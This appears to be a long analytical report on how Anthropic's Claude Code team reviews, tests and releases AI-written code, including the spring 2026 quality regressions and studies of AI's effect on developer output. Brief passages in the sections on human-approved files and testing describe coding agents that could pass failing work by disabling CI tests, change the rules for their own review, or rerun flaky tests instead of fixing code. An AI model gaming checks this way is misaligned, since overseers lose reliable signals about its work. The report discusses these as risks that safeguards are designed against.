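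When a developer opens a pull request, several Claude agents look for bugs in it at the same time. They check what they find, drop the false alarms and rank the rest by severity. The developer then gets a summary and a comment beside each bug. At launch, an average review took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25. In 2025, Claude Code engineers each opened about five pull requests a day. A single review of each would cost $1,500 to $2,500 per engineer over 20 working days, while Uber's later limit for a whole AI coding tool was $1,500 a month.

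The share of Anthropic's pull requests that got substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the reviewer. People had evidently been approving many changes without substantive comment, though some of those changes won't have needed any. The increase doesn't measure how many more bugs the company caught before release. Anthropic also said that engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but engineers can ignore a comment they disagree with, so the share of false alarms may be higher.

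The agents found issues in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 issues. For pull requests under 50 lines, the figures were 31% and 0.5. But they found more issues per line in the small ones, at least 10 per 1,000 lines compared with fewer than 7.5 in the large ones. Large changes may contain more routine code, or the agents may miss more issues in them. In one case, the agents flagged a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken authentication for a production service. The engineer fixed it before merging and later said they wouldn't have caught it on their own.

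### The quality of Claude's code

In its June 2026 report, Anthropic used "good code" to mean code that works and that other engineers can understand and build on. Many of its staff believed that Claude's code was harder to understand and build on than human code in late 2025 but roughly as good by the time of the report, though not everyone agreed. The company expected Claude's code to be better within the year. So when Wolff gave his talk, Claude already contributed to 90% of what his team shipped, but many people at Anthropic thought its code was worse than their own. That may help explain the "crap code" he mentioned finding.

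These are opinions, but Anthropic also measured whether the code works. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. Another Claude counted a session as a success if it judged that the agent had clearly done the job without needing corrections. A session can pass that test and still leave a bug that nobody notices until later.

The company also tried its automated reviewer on old code. If Claude had reviewed every change, it would have stopped about a third of the bugs that led to earlier incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site. That is useful, because skilled engineers had missed all of these bugs. But the other two thirds would still have reached users, so a team that wants its people to read less code needs other checks as well.

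### One fix, from laptop to users

Wang (2026), with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, set out those checks on 15 October in *How the Claude Code team does code review*. The team wants to merge most pull requests with no more than one person involved, who can be the author, and without an increase in reverts or incidents. It tracks how many people approve each pull request, how many comments they write and how long the change waits for them. If reverts or incidents go up, people will use the time they saved in review to make repairs.

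A 2025 bug made Ctrl-Y paste deleted lines back in the wrong order. If it turned up today, the fix would go through roughly these steps.

Claude writes the fix, along with a test that deletes three lines, presses Ctrl-Y and checks their order. Claude then runs all the tests, builds the program and runs a linter, a tool that flags common mistakes. A second agent reads the change in a fresh context, without seeing the conversation in which the first agent wrote the code. If the first agent had wrongly concluded that the newest line should come back first, the second would start without that assumption.

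The author then opens a pull request, and CI repeats the checks on several operating systems. Any failure blocks the merge. Meanwhile, several agents search for bugs, and other agents vote on each finding. Suppose one agent reports that Ctrl-Y crashes when the user hasn't deleted anything, and another reports that a long paste could freeze the screen. The voters look at the code, confirm the crash and reject the freeze, so the author sees only the crash. A separate review looks for security flaws. An open finding from either review blocks the merge. Anthropic's *Code Review* says that in the product launched for customers, findings neither approved nor blocked a pull request.

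Next, a classifier determines whether the change needs approval from zero, one or two people. The Ctrl-Y fix is small and easy to undo, so it might need only one approval or none.

The approved fix joins a merge queue, where the checks run again with the fix applied to the latest version of the main code, because two changes that pass separately can fail together. For example, a colleague might have just renamed a function that the fix still calls by its old name. Failures like this become more common as a team merges more changes.

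After the merge, the change sits behind a feature flag and Anthropic's staff use it first. It then goes to users on the "latest" release channel, and later to those on "stable". The author and the on-call engineer watch for problems. They can turn off the flag, revert the change or merge a further repair ("fix forward"). This is close to what Wolff recommended in his talk, but with much more checking before the merge.

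### Which changes always need a person

When Anthropic launched the reviewer in March, it said that approving a pull request was "still a human call". In July, Cat Wu told Willison that Claude alone reviewed changes to the "outer layers" of the product. The team had taken more than six months to reach that point. People reviewed everything at first, then stopped reviewing particular files once Claude was catching 100% of the issues in them. That percentage counts only issues that somebody found, so a bug that both Claude and the human reviewers missed wouldn't have lowered it.

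Changes to some files always need a person's approval. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) writes that these files include billing code, the auto-updater and CI configuration files, and that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. Thariq Shihipar gave Willison another example, the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model. A code owner, who is a named engineer, must approve every change to them. Code owners also review all the most critical changes to the core of the product.

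Being strict about these files makes sense because a mistake in them can disable later safeguards. If a bad release breaks the auto-updater, users' copies of Claude Code can't download the release that repairs it. An agent that could edit the CI files could get a failing change through by switching off the test. And turning off a flag doesn't refund an overcharged customer.

For everything else, the team has to choose how much risk to accept without human review. Meta sets a cut-off using a model, described in *RADAR at Meta* (2026), that predicts how likely each change is to cause an incident and ranks it against others. Raising the cut-off for automatic approval from the 25th percentile of risk to the 50th let Meta automate about 60% of changes, and its safety measures held up. A company that adjusts its cut-off this way learns from the resulting incidents when it has gone too far.

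On 23 November Anthropic started selling much of its own process. *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) describes two agents that work alongside the existing reviewer. One deals with failed checks, conflicts and review comments, and Anthropic designed it not to approve or merge anything. The other approves pull requests under a policy that the customer writes and keeps as a file alongside the code, so the customer decides how much human review remains.

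Developers can also try this on their own pull requests with the `/ship` command, which watches a pull request for up to seven days and works on any feedback. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) warns that the command starts by committing all of the developer's pending changes, except files whose names look like secrets and files that set rules, such as the project's instructions to Claude and its GitHub settings. Developers have to commit the files that set rules by hand, because otherwise an agent might change the rules for its own review unnoticed.

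### Fewer reverts per change, but perhaps more in total

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into the Claude Code codebase more than doubled, according to Wang, and the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts may still have gone up. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, the team would have made 1.2 times as many reverts as before (2 × 0.6).

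Both published figures are lower bounds, so the true total could be higher or lower than that. The June figures in this table are invented, and each September row except the first is consistent with what the team published.

| | Merged | Share reverted | Reverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| September, exactly double and exactly 40% lower | 2,000 | 3% | 60 |
| September, if volume tripled | 3,000 | 2.9% | 87 |
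| September, if the share fell by 60% | 2,200 | 2% | 44 |

When the volume of changes doubles, the share reverted has to fall by half to keep the total number of reverts steady. Here the volume more than doubled, so if the share fell by 40% to 50%, the total rose. The team would probably have said so if the share had fallen by more than half, so a modest rise in total reverts seems likely. This may be worthwhile if the extra changes are useful, but the total number of faults still affects users.

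Counting reverts also misses failures that the team handles by turning off a flag or fixing the bug in another pull request. According to *When code review starts looking like test infrastructure* (claudenews, 2026), the team may have handled some faults by turning off flags, and may have become better at picking low-risk work for its agents. The share of pull requests reverted would also fall if engineers split the same work into smaller pull requests and reverted only the faulty piece.

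We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the automated reviewer. Anthropic calls Claude's review "one layer of a broader process" when it repeats these figures to customers. The models also changed over the summer, so Claude may have been writing better code by September. The results are good evidence that the team could merge twice as much without its failure rate rising, which was its goal.

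### Fifty rounds in one night

The process has also gone wrong in ways that a team of people would have noticed sooner. InfoQ reported that one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. In each round, the reviewer raises findings, an agent changes the code, and the code goes back for review. If every round produces something new to fix, the loop never ends.

The reviewer also spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. A large codebase can yield findings about existing code almost indefinitely, which may partly explain such loops. In paddo's own loop, on a change to a payments feature, each round found more bugs in refund handling. Many were real, but some may have come from the previous round's fixes. At the launch price of $15 to $25 per review, 50 reviews would have cost a customer $750 to $1,250.

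The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. If code still has serious bugs after three repairs, the design may be the problem, as it was with Wolff's persistent shell, and an agent that keeps patching the code may never discover that. The cap gives some work back to people, but at a point where they can help.

### Scoring the reviewer on past incidents

Wu told Willison that when a bug causes an incident, the team looks at the pull request that introduced it and works out how the automated reviewer could have caught it. The team then adds that pull request to a set of evals. According to paddo, the team drops any change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model unless the new version scores higher on the set. The team also runs new models through the set, and Wu said it checked that Fable was strictly better than Opus 4.8 before switching.

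Suppose the set has 60 incidents and the current reviewer catches 24 of them. If a new version catches 27, the difference may be due to chance, so the team would need to run both versions several times. It would also need to count false alarms, because a reviewer that flagged every line would catch all 60.

Past incidents make good test cases because a person or an automated check has already missed each one. They can't represent kinds of bugs the team hasn't had yet, though, and a product that changes this quickly will keep producing new kinds.

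### Three kinds of test

In November, Osmani described how the team wants agents to check their own work before anyone reviews it. He wrote that an engineer can run only one or two agents at a time if he has to check everything himself, but dozens or hundreds if the agents can verify their own results. In an internal Anthropic trial where Claude generated structured files, having a separate grader check them against a list of criteria raised the success rate by up to 10 percentage points.

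Osmani recommends three kinds of test, starting with end-to-end tests, which run a whole feature as a user would, for example by adding an item to a shopping cart, checking out and reaching the confirmation page. A unit test covers one small piece of code, so an agent can pass it and still break the feature. A failing unit test may also report only that something timed out after 30 seconds. In his example, the end-to-end test shows that the "Place order" button never became active because the payment form hadn't loaded, which gives the agent something specific to fix.

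For a property test, an engineer or agent writes a statement that should always be true, and a program generates thousands of inputs to try to break it. For example, the statement could be that encoding something and then decoding it gives back the original, or that an account balance never goes below zero. For Claude Code's text input, it could be that pressing End always puts the cursor after the last character. Testing this with random Unicode text might well have found the End key bug before a user did, because some of the text would include accented letters made of two code points. Osmani argues for property tests because the inputs don't depend on the assumptions of the agent that wrote the code.

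A differential test runs an old system and its replacement on the same inputs and compares the results. Any difference is either a bug or an intended change, so the team keeps a list of the changes it has approved. When Wolff's friend made typing faster, a test like this could have checked that the new code wrapped every line in the same place as the old. It would have been more awkward for the shell, where variables set with `export` stopped carrying over between commands. The test would have flagged this every time until Wolff added it to the list. A differential test also treats any bug in the old system as correct behaviour.

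All three kinds can mislead an agent if the team doesn't maintain them. When a test sometimes fails for no reason, agents learn to run it again instead of fixing the code. When tests are slow, agents run them less often and on larger batches of changes, so it is hard to tell which change caused a failure.

### Every reviewer is Claude

The agents that hunt for bugs, the ones that vote and the ones that review security are all Claude, and so is the agent that wrote the code. Paddo argues that they will tend to miss the same things.

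Suppose one reviewer misses 30% of bugs. If a second reviewer misses 30% independently of the first, only 9% get past both. If the second misses exactly the same bugs, 30% get past both. Voting doesn't catch the bugs they all miss, because the agents only vote on bugs that one of them has already reported.

To see how much this mattered, paddo went through logs from 20 September to 27 October. In 51 cases, Codex, Grok or Gemini had reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. One bug counted a refund twice after a timeout at the payments company Stripe. Another let one user read another user's files. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong, so a person or Claude has to check them.

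Paddo calls these numbers "a signal, not a benchmark" and lists several weaknesses:

- Claude's reviews ran at medium effort.
- Some code changed between the two reviews, so a few of the bugs were new.
- A single large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 serious cases.
- A small model extracted the counts from the logs, and paddo only spot-checked them.

The 44 serious bugs also came from only about ten changes, so the 51 reviews are far from independent. And there is no comparison with a second review by the same Claude model, which might have found some of these bugs too.

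Paddo's tests of how well models write code do include repeated runs. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini passed them every time. This is better evidence that a model can have a consistent blind spot, though it comes from writing code rather than reviewing it. On another change, no model from any lab passed, so a second model won't catch everything.

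Other developers have reached the same conclusion. In *My Robot Army*, Bronsdon (2026) says he no longer reads code and tells readers to stop too, unless they work on truly critical systems. But he also recommends having a second family of models review the code.

In the Claude Code team's defence, much of its process doesn't rely on a model to catch mistakes. A type checker or a test on Windows gives the same result whoever wrote the code, and staff use each feature before customers do. But if Claude misunderstands what a feature should do, it can write the same mistake into both the code and the tests. Anthropic might hesitate to send unreleased code to a competitor for review, although it could run an open-weight model on its own computers.

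The team could settle the question by running another company's model on the set of past incidents it already has and checking whether that model catches bugs that Claude misses. If that model catches only bugs that Claude also catches, a second model isn't worth the extra false alarms.

### Code that nobody fully knows

The October post also drew criticism for the team's view, reported by InfoQ, that nobody keeps or needs a complete mental model of the Claude Code codebase.

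Code review used to spread this knowledge. In *Agentic Code Review* (2026), written four months before the post he co-authored, Osmani recalled that teams learned how a system fitted together as a side effect of reading each other's changes. Wang et al. also count shared understanding as one of the two purposes of review. If most changes merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, most colleagues will never see them.

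The team answers that Claude can explain any part of the code when somebody needs it. Shihipar told Willison that engineers sometimes make a separate document to explain a complicated pull request to reviewers. He also said that "no one knows every branching part" of a codebase. This was true of large programs long before coding agents, and companies managed because different people knew different parts.

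*Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head* (claudenews, 2026) objects that Claude now both writes the code and explains it, so the team needs a good way to tell when Claude is confident and wrong. Engineers can check some explanations by experiment. If Claude says the program warns users when the disk is full, an engineer can fill a disk and see. But somebody first has to suspect the explanation is wrong, and that usually takes some knowledge of the system. Wolff gave up on his database after a friend showed him a page of SQLite's documentation that he hadn't known to look for.

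Having someone who has read the code matters most when something fails and nobody knows why. One employee quoted in Anthropic's June report described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The core of Claude Code still has a code owner who has read every change. In the outer layers, the engineer on call may be reading the code for the first time during the incident, with Claude's help.

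## Case five: the faulty releases of spring 2026

In March and April 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had got worse. It still started normally, but it seemed forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tool. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic's postmortem of 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes the company had made within six weeks. All three were in the harness, not the model. Willison (2026) wrote the next day that the complaints were "grounded in real problems".

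| Change | Released | How it came to light | Corrected | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | Users complained soon afterwards | 7 April for some users, 20–24 April for others | 34 days, or about seven weeks |
| Old reasoning deleted on every turn | 26 March | Anthropic needed over a week to confirm the cause | 10 April | 15 days |
| Word limits on Claude's replies | 16 April | Wider evals during the investigation | 20 April | 4 days |

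### Less reasoning by default

Claude Code has an effort setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. More reasoning usually gives better work, but it takes longer and uses more of the customer's allowance. In February the default was high, and the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In the team's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less waiting on most tasks, so on 4 March the team made medium the default.

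The team disclosed this. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68* reproduces the release note, which called medium effort "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness", and a message inside the program gave the reasons. When users said Claude Code felt less intelligent, the team added startup notices and a selector to make the setting easier to find. Most people stayed on medium anyway, and the team eventually reversed the decision.

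Anthropic dates the reversal to 7 April, but its changelog for that day covers only business customers and people who pay by usage or through a cloud provider. According to its release notes, individual Pro and Max subscribers who used Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 got high effort back in the week of 20 April. Max subscribers therefore waited 47 to 51 days for the reversal.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) counts this among three problems that Anthropic's evals failed to catch. That seems wrong, because the evals did show a small loss. The team saw it and misjudged how much users would mind.

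### Deleted reasoning

On every turn, Claude Code sends the model the whole conversation again, including the model's earlier reasoning. To save work, Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy in a cache, but they delete it if the user sends nothing for long enough, which makes the next message slow and expensive. Boris Cherny explained on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that a user who returned to a 900,000-token conversation after an hour could use up a significant part of their allowance with one message.

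On 26 March the team released a change to reduce this cost. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to leave out the old reasoning once. A bug made it do so on every later turn as well, keeping only the latest block of reasoning each time.

Suppose a user comes back from lunch and asks Claude to speed up a payment page. Claude works out that it must leave one function alone because the refund code also depends on it. A couple of turns later, that reasoning is gone. Claude can still see its edits, but not why it left that function alone, so it may now change it.

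After the deletions, the cached copy also no longer matched the conversation, so the servers had to process much of it again. Anthropic believes this is why some users were reaching their usage limits sooner than expected, a problem the change was supposed to prevent.

The bug got past human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. A test could easily miss it, because the correct and faulty programs behave identically on the first message after an hour's break. To catch the bug, a test has to simulate that break and then send at least two messages.

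Two unrelated experiments made staff unlikely to see the bug. One, which ran only inside the company, changed how Anthropic's servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most terminal sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tried the public version.

Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the pull requests responsible. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code repositories, but it missed the bug with Opus 4.6. The bug came from how Claude Code, Anthropic's API and the model's reasoning interacted, so a reviewer with access to only one repository lacked part of the evidence. Anthropic didn't say how many attempts it made or how many false alarms came with the correct finding. Opus 4.7 was released six days after Anthropic fixed the bug, so customers couldn't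 have used that model to catch a similar one in March.

Anthropic hasn't said whether Claude wrote the faulty code. The other two changes were product decisions that the program carried out as intended.

### A limit of 25 words

Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, so before its release on 16 April, the team added a line to Claude Code's standing instructions telling the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss of quality.

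While investigating the complaints, the team ran a wider set of evals and removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did, a method called ablation. One eval showed a 3% drop with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The team removed the limits in the 20 April release.

Five months earlier, Wolff had wanted "very sensitive evals" for this kind of small prompt change, but the evals the team chose to run before the release didn't catch it.

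A drop of this size is hard to measure. Suppose the word limits reduce Claude's success rate from 80% to 77%. The team needs about 2,900 independent attempts with each version of the instructions to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. If the instructions have 50 lines, testing the removal of each one on three models takes more than 440,000 attempts.

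More attempts at the same tasks might still have missed the drop, which appeared in one eval from the wider set. Anthropic also found that the line caused the damage in combination with other changes to the instructions, so a test of that line alone could have missed it. Wolff was right about sensitivity, but the evals also have to cover the kind of work that the change damages.

### Why nobody could be sure

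Anthropic began looking into the reports in early March but found them hard to tell apart from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published two months before Wolff's talk, describes three infrastructure bugs that made Claude's responses worse in August and early September 2025. The first complaints about those bugs had also been hard to distinguish from normal variation.

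Suppose 20,000 people use a program each day and about 200 of them, usually between 170 and 230, complain about its quality. A new bug makes 1,000 of these users three times as likely to complain. They send 30 complaints instead of 10, so the total rises to about 220, which is within the normal range. If the bug instead stopped those 1,000 people from starting the program, and only one in ten reported it, the team would get 100 reports of a failure that almost nobody had reported the day before. Wolff's database crashes were discovered in less than a week.

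One person can also demonstrate a crash by restarting the program, but one bad result from Claude proves little because its work varies from run to run. Users may doubt their own impressions too. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions a theory that users had got used to Claude and begun to notice its flaws. This theory was reasonable at the time, but it turned out to be at best a small part of the explanation.

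The overlap between the three changes added to the confusion. Each affected different users at different times, so people described different symptoms. The team was also releasing other changes throughout, and its changelog lists ten versions between 26 March and the one that fixed the deleted reasoning. Three of them, two from 1 April and one from 8 April, repaired other faults that made the cache fail, so anybody investigating the complaints about usage limits could easily have thought that those repairs had solved the problem.

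### What the users did

Some users backed their complaints with data. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, analysed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had become more likely to edit before researching the problem, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ notes that the postmortem doesn't confirm all her claims but that the symptoms closely match the faults Anthropic found.

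Cherny, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, thanked her for the analysis. He pointed to the lower effort setting and to a change that hid Claude's reasoning on screen but didn't affect the reasoning itself. The company was slower to tell users about the bug. Its changelog for 10 April doesn't mention the fix for the deleted reasoning. Six days later, Axios reported that Anthropic had answered its questions by referring it to Cherny's 6 March post about how to change the effort setting.

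LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need information during an incident, not just a detailed explanation weeks later. It calls all three changes silent, but Anthropic had announced the lower effort setting. Users had no way to know about the other two, and many spent weeks wondering whether they were doing something wrong.

Anthropic said in the postmortem that it was able to find and fix the problems thanks to users who sent reports through the program's feedback command or posted specific examples that engineers could reproduce. So the team learned from its users, as Wolff recommended, but much more slowly than it could release code.

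### Slower releases for some changes

Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code and to give its automated reviewer access to more repositories. It also promised to run a broad set of evals on each model for every change to the standing instructions. It told its coding agents to apply any change meant for one model only to that model. Anthropic had added the word limits in response to Opus 4.7's habits, but they had also applied to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

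Anthropic would add a waiting period and a gradual release for any change that might make Claude less capable. A gradual release makes a slow decline much easier to see. If 5% of users, chosen at random, get the new instructions and everyone else keeps the old ones, the team can compare the two groups on the same day. Growing familiarity with Claude would affect both groups equally, as would any other change that went to everybody.

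This makes some releases slower than Wolff wanted. A small group produces less evidence per day, so the team has to wait longer to detect a small loss. In return, far fewer people use the worse version in the meantime.

### The release that exposed the source code

On 30 March, while the reasoning bug was still in the product, Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with a file that gave outsiders access to the program's source code. Users noticed the mistake within hours.

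Companies that keep their code private usually run it through a bundler, which combines the original files and makes them hard to read. A source map links the bundled code back to the original so that engineers can trace errors. Anthropic had accidentally included one in the package. Chaofan Shou found it and announced the discovery on X. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive of the full source on Anthropic's cloud storage. The Hacker News (2026) put the total at nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines.

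Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error" and said that it hadn't exposed any customer data or credentials. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) cites a security researcher who said that somebody seemed to have taken a shortcut around the normal safeguards. Anthropic denied this. If the safeguards ran normally, they weren't designed to catch this mistake, even though an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025. An automated check that refuses to publish any package containing a source map would be simple to write.

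Anthropic withdrew the version promptly, and its changelog now skips from 2.1.87 to 2.1.89. By then people had copied the code more than 40,000 times on GitHub, according to *Inside Claude Code*. Moving a pointer back to the last good version, as Wolff recommended, changes future downloads but doesn't delete the copies people already have.

Feature flags didn't keep unreleased features secret either. The code contained dozens of flags for features Anthropic had built but not released, and anyone with the source could read how those features worked. Outside developers had already reverse-engineered parts of Claude Code, so Axios thought competitors mainly gained the list of future features.

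### What a rollback can repair

Fast rollback works best when a fault is obvious and does no lasting damage. If a release crashes at startup, the team finds out quickly and restores the previous version, and users mostly just lose some time.

Restoring the old version took up little of the 15 days needed to fix the deleted reasoning. If it took the team an hour, making it instant would have saved only that hour, while a gradual release that revealed the bug in three days would have saved 12 days.

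Even then, a rollback repairs only Claude Code, not the work people did with it. If Claude forgot why it had left a function alone and then broke it, the broken function stayed in the user's project after 10 April. One Reddit user pointed out that people watching Claude can spot and correct poor work, but that in automated pipelines the damage may not appear until several tasks later. Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits on 23 April, which restored some of their allowance but didn't repair any code.

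Once somebody copied the source code, the damage was permanent, so the team could have prevented it only by checking the package before publishing it. The team couldn't have identified the risky changes by their size, since one of these faults came from two short sentences of instructions and another from a single extra file.

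## Case six: output measured at other companies

Anthropic's engineers build the tool they work with, so other companies are a better place to check whether making code easier to write leads to more finished software. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses emailed its engineers a target: use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for two AI coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code, and set no limit on their use.

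*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In early 2025, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026, ten months after the email, the average was 44.3, 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored, close to Wolff's figure for Claude Code.

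AI may not have caused all of this increase. The researchers measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, and compared that with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started, and kept rising as they used AI more. The main estimate is that AI had multiplied a developer's output by 1.46 by April 2026. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026, when output rose for everyone at once, including people with no recorded AI use. Better models or automated review could have raised their output too, so the researchers put AI's effect between about 1.5 and 2.09 times.

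Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods put the average gain after adoption at only 14% and 18%, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The researchers couldn't measure what the added code accomplished. The gain was mostly in newer code. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones.

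Microsoft's gain was smaller. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied the company's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's rival Copilot CLI from January to April 2026. They used the output of engineers who had neither tool to predict how many pull requests early adopters would have merged without them. The adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with a plausible range of 14.5% to 33.7%. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened three months earlier, they found no effect, as expected. Microsoft's engineers already had AI in their code editors, so the 24% is the gain beyond what those editors provided. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and they acknowledge that counting merged pull requests doesn't measure the value they deliver.

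### What happened to review

At the company with the target, total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of 1.5. Each person therefore had about twice as many to review, and the company turned to automated reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
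| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without a word roughly doubled.

He and colleagues also measured how long each stage took, comparing AI-authored pull requests with others by the same person in the same month and adjusting for size. The AI-authored ones took about 3% less time from the first commit to when the pull request was opened. But they took 22% longer overall, mostly because of the wait between the first human review and the merge. The comparison leaves out any time AI saved before the first commit, which could be a lot if an agent writes the whole change before committing anything.

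Delays across the company peaked in 2025 and then eased because the company sent fewer changes through careful review. The review itself didn't get faster. Among merged changes that a person had commented on, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge.

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, but reverts per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level. Anthropic's own falling revert rate probably hid a modest rise in total reverts in the same way. He and his colleagues see no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but they had no data on bugs or outages.

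Faros AI sells software for tracking engineering teams. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, reports that Faros followed 22,000 developers and found that review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than output. Faros benefits commercially when companies worry about these problems, so its figures need an independent check.

People have also reviewed AI-written changes less often in open source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. The gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, so it seems to come from a few people who submit many changes.

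### From code to releases

A merged pull request may still be far from a product that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the output of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, from lines of code to releases. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people used AI, and compared how much each person's output had changed 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

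The study covers three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types. Interactive agents, including Claude Code, work while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task unattended and then open a pull request. The last column combines all three.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +1,630% |
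| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +30% |

Some of the drop at the top of the table may be due only to AI writing longer code, but that can't explain why commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%.

The release figures are the weakest part of the study. Most developers had released nothing in the weeks before adoption, so the researchers had to leave them out. Claude Code users made 29% more releases, but the estimates for the other two interactive tools were close to zero. People may adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. As a check, the researchers looked at developers who adopted Docker, which isn't an AI tool, and found 23% more commits in the long run. That is far below the gain from agents, but it suggests some of the agents'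 gain might have happened without them.

Counting releases also misses any growth in what each release contains. The number of Claude Code versions per month hardly changed while the number of changelog entries multiplied, so a count of releases would show almost no gain.

The two studies differ on why the gains grew. Demirer and colleagues found that commits by the earliest Claude Code adopters rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which suggests that better models were the reason. The study by He and colleagues found no extra gain for AI users after the same release, but few of the company's developers still worked without AI, so the comparison group was small.

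### Why the gain shrinks at each stage

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which every stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. Somebody has to turn code into a sensible change, review it, and decide when the product is ready. If people put in the same effort as before, extra code helps less and less:

G = (θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

A is the factor by which one stage's output grows, and G is the factor by which the next stage's output grows as a result. θ measures how strongly a stage depends on the one before it. σ measures how easily extra material from the earlier stage can replace human effort. The researchers chose the values that best fit the autocomplete results, about 0.75 for θ and 0.25 for σ, which makes ρ equal to −3.

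With these values, doubling one stage's output raises the next stage's output by 43%. Even an unlimited supply raises it by only 59%, because the human effort hasn't changed. This closely resembles Amdahl's law, except that the loss repeats at every stage.

Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%. From that increase, a five-stage model predicts a 9.1% rise in releases, close to the measured 10%. It also predicts that a tool that wrote unlimited code and did nothing else would raise releases by 9.5%. If the model is right, by 2022 writing code faster could barely raise releases any further.

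Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, about twice what the model predicts for a tool that only writes code. The researchers think this is because agents also help with later steps, such as preparing commits and pull requests. A small improvement near the end of the process can therefore be worth more than a much larger one at the start.

The researchers acknowledge that their model is very simplified. It uses the same two values for every stage and leaves out the possibility that developers use time saved on coding to do reviews. Fitting two adjustable values to five measurements is also a weak test. The measured decline doesn't depend on the model, though, and the researchers conclude that the bottleneck is moving from writing code to reviewing it, integrating it and getting it to users.

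### More apps, but no more use

They also looked for the extra software in app stores. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. Google's Play Store recovered modestly after a long decline, and SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, saw little change.

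Total use of new apps didn't rise. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and the totals were flat or falling in Apple's, Google's and Chrome's stores. In Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

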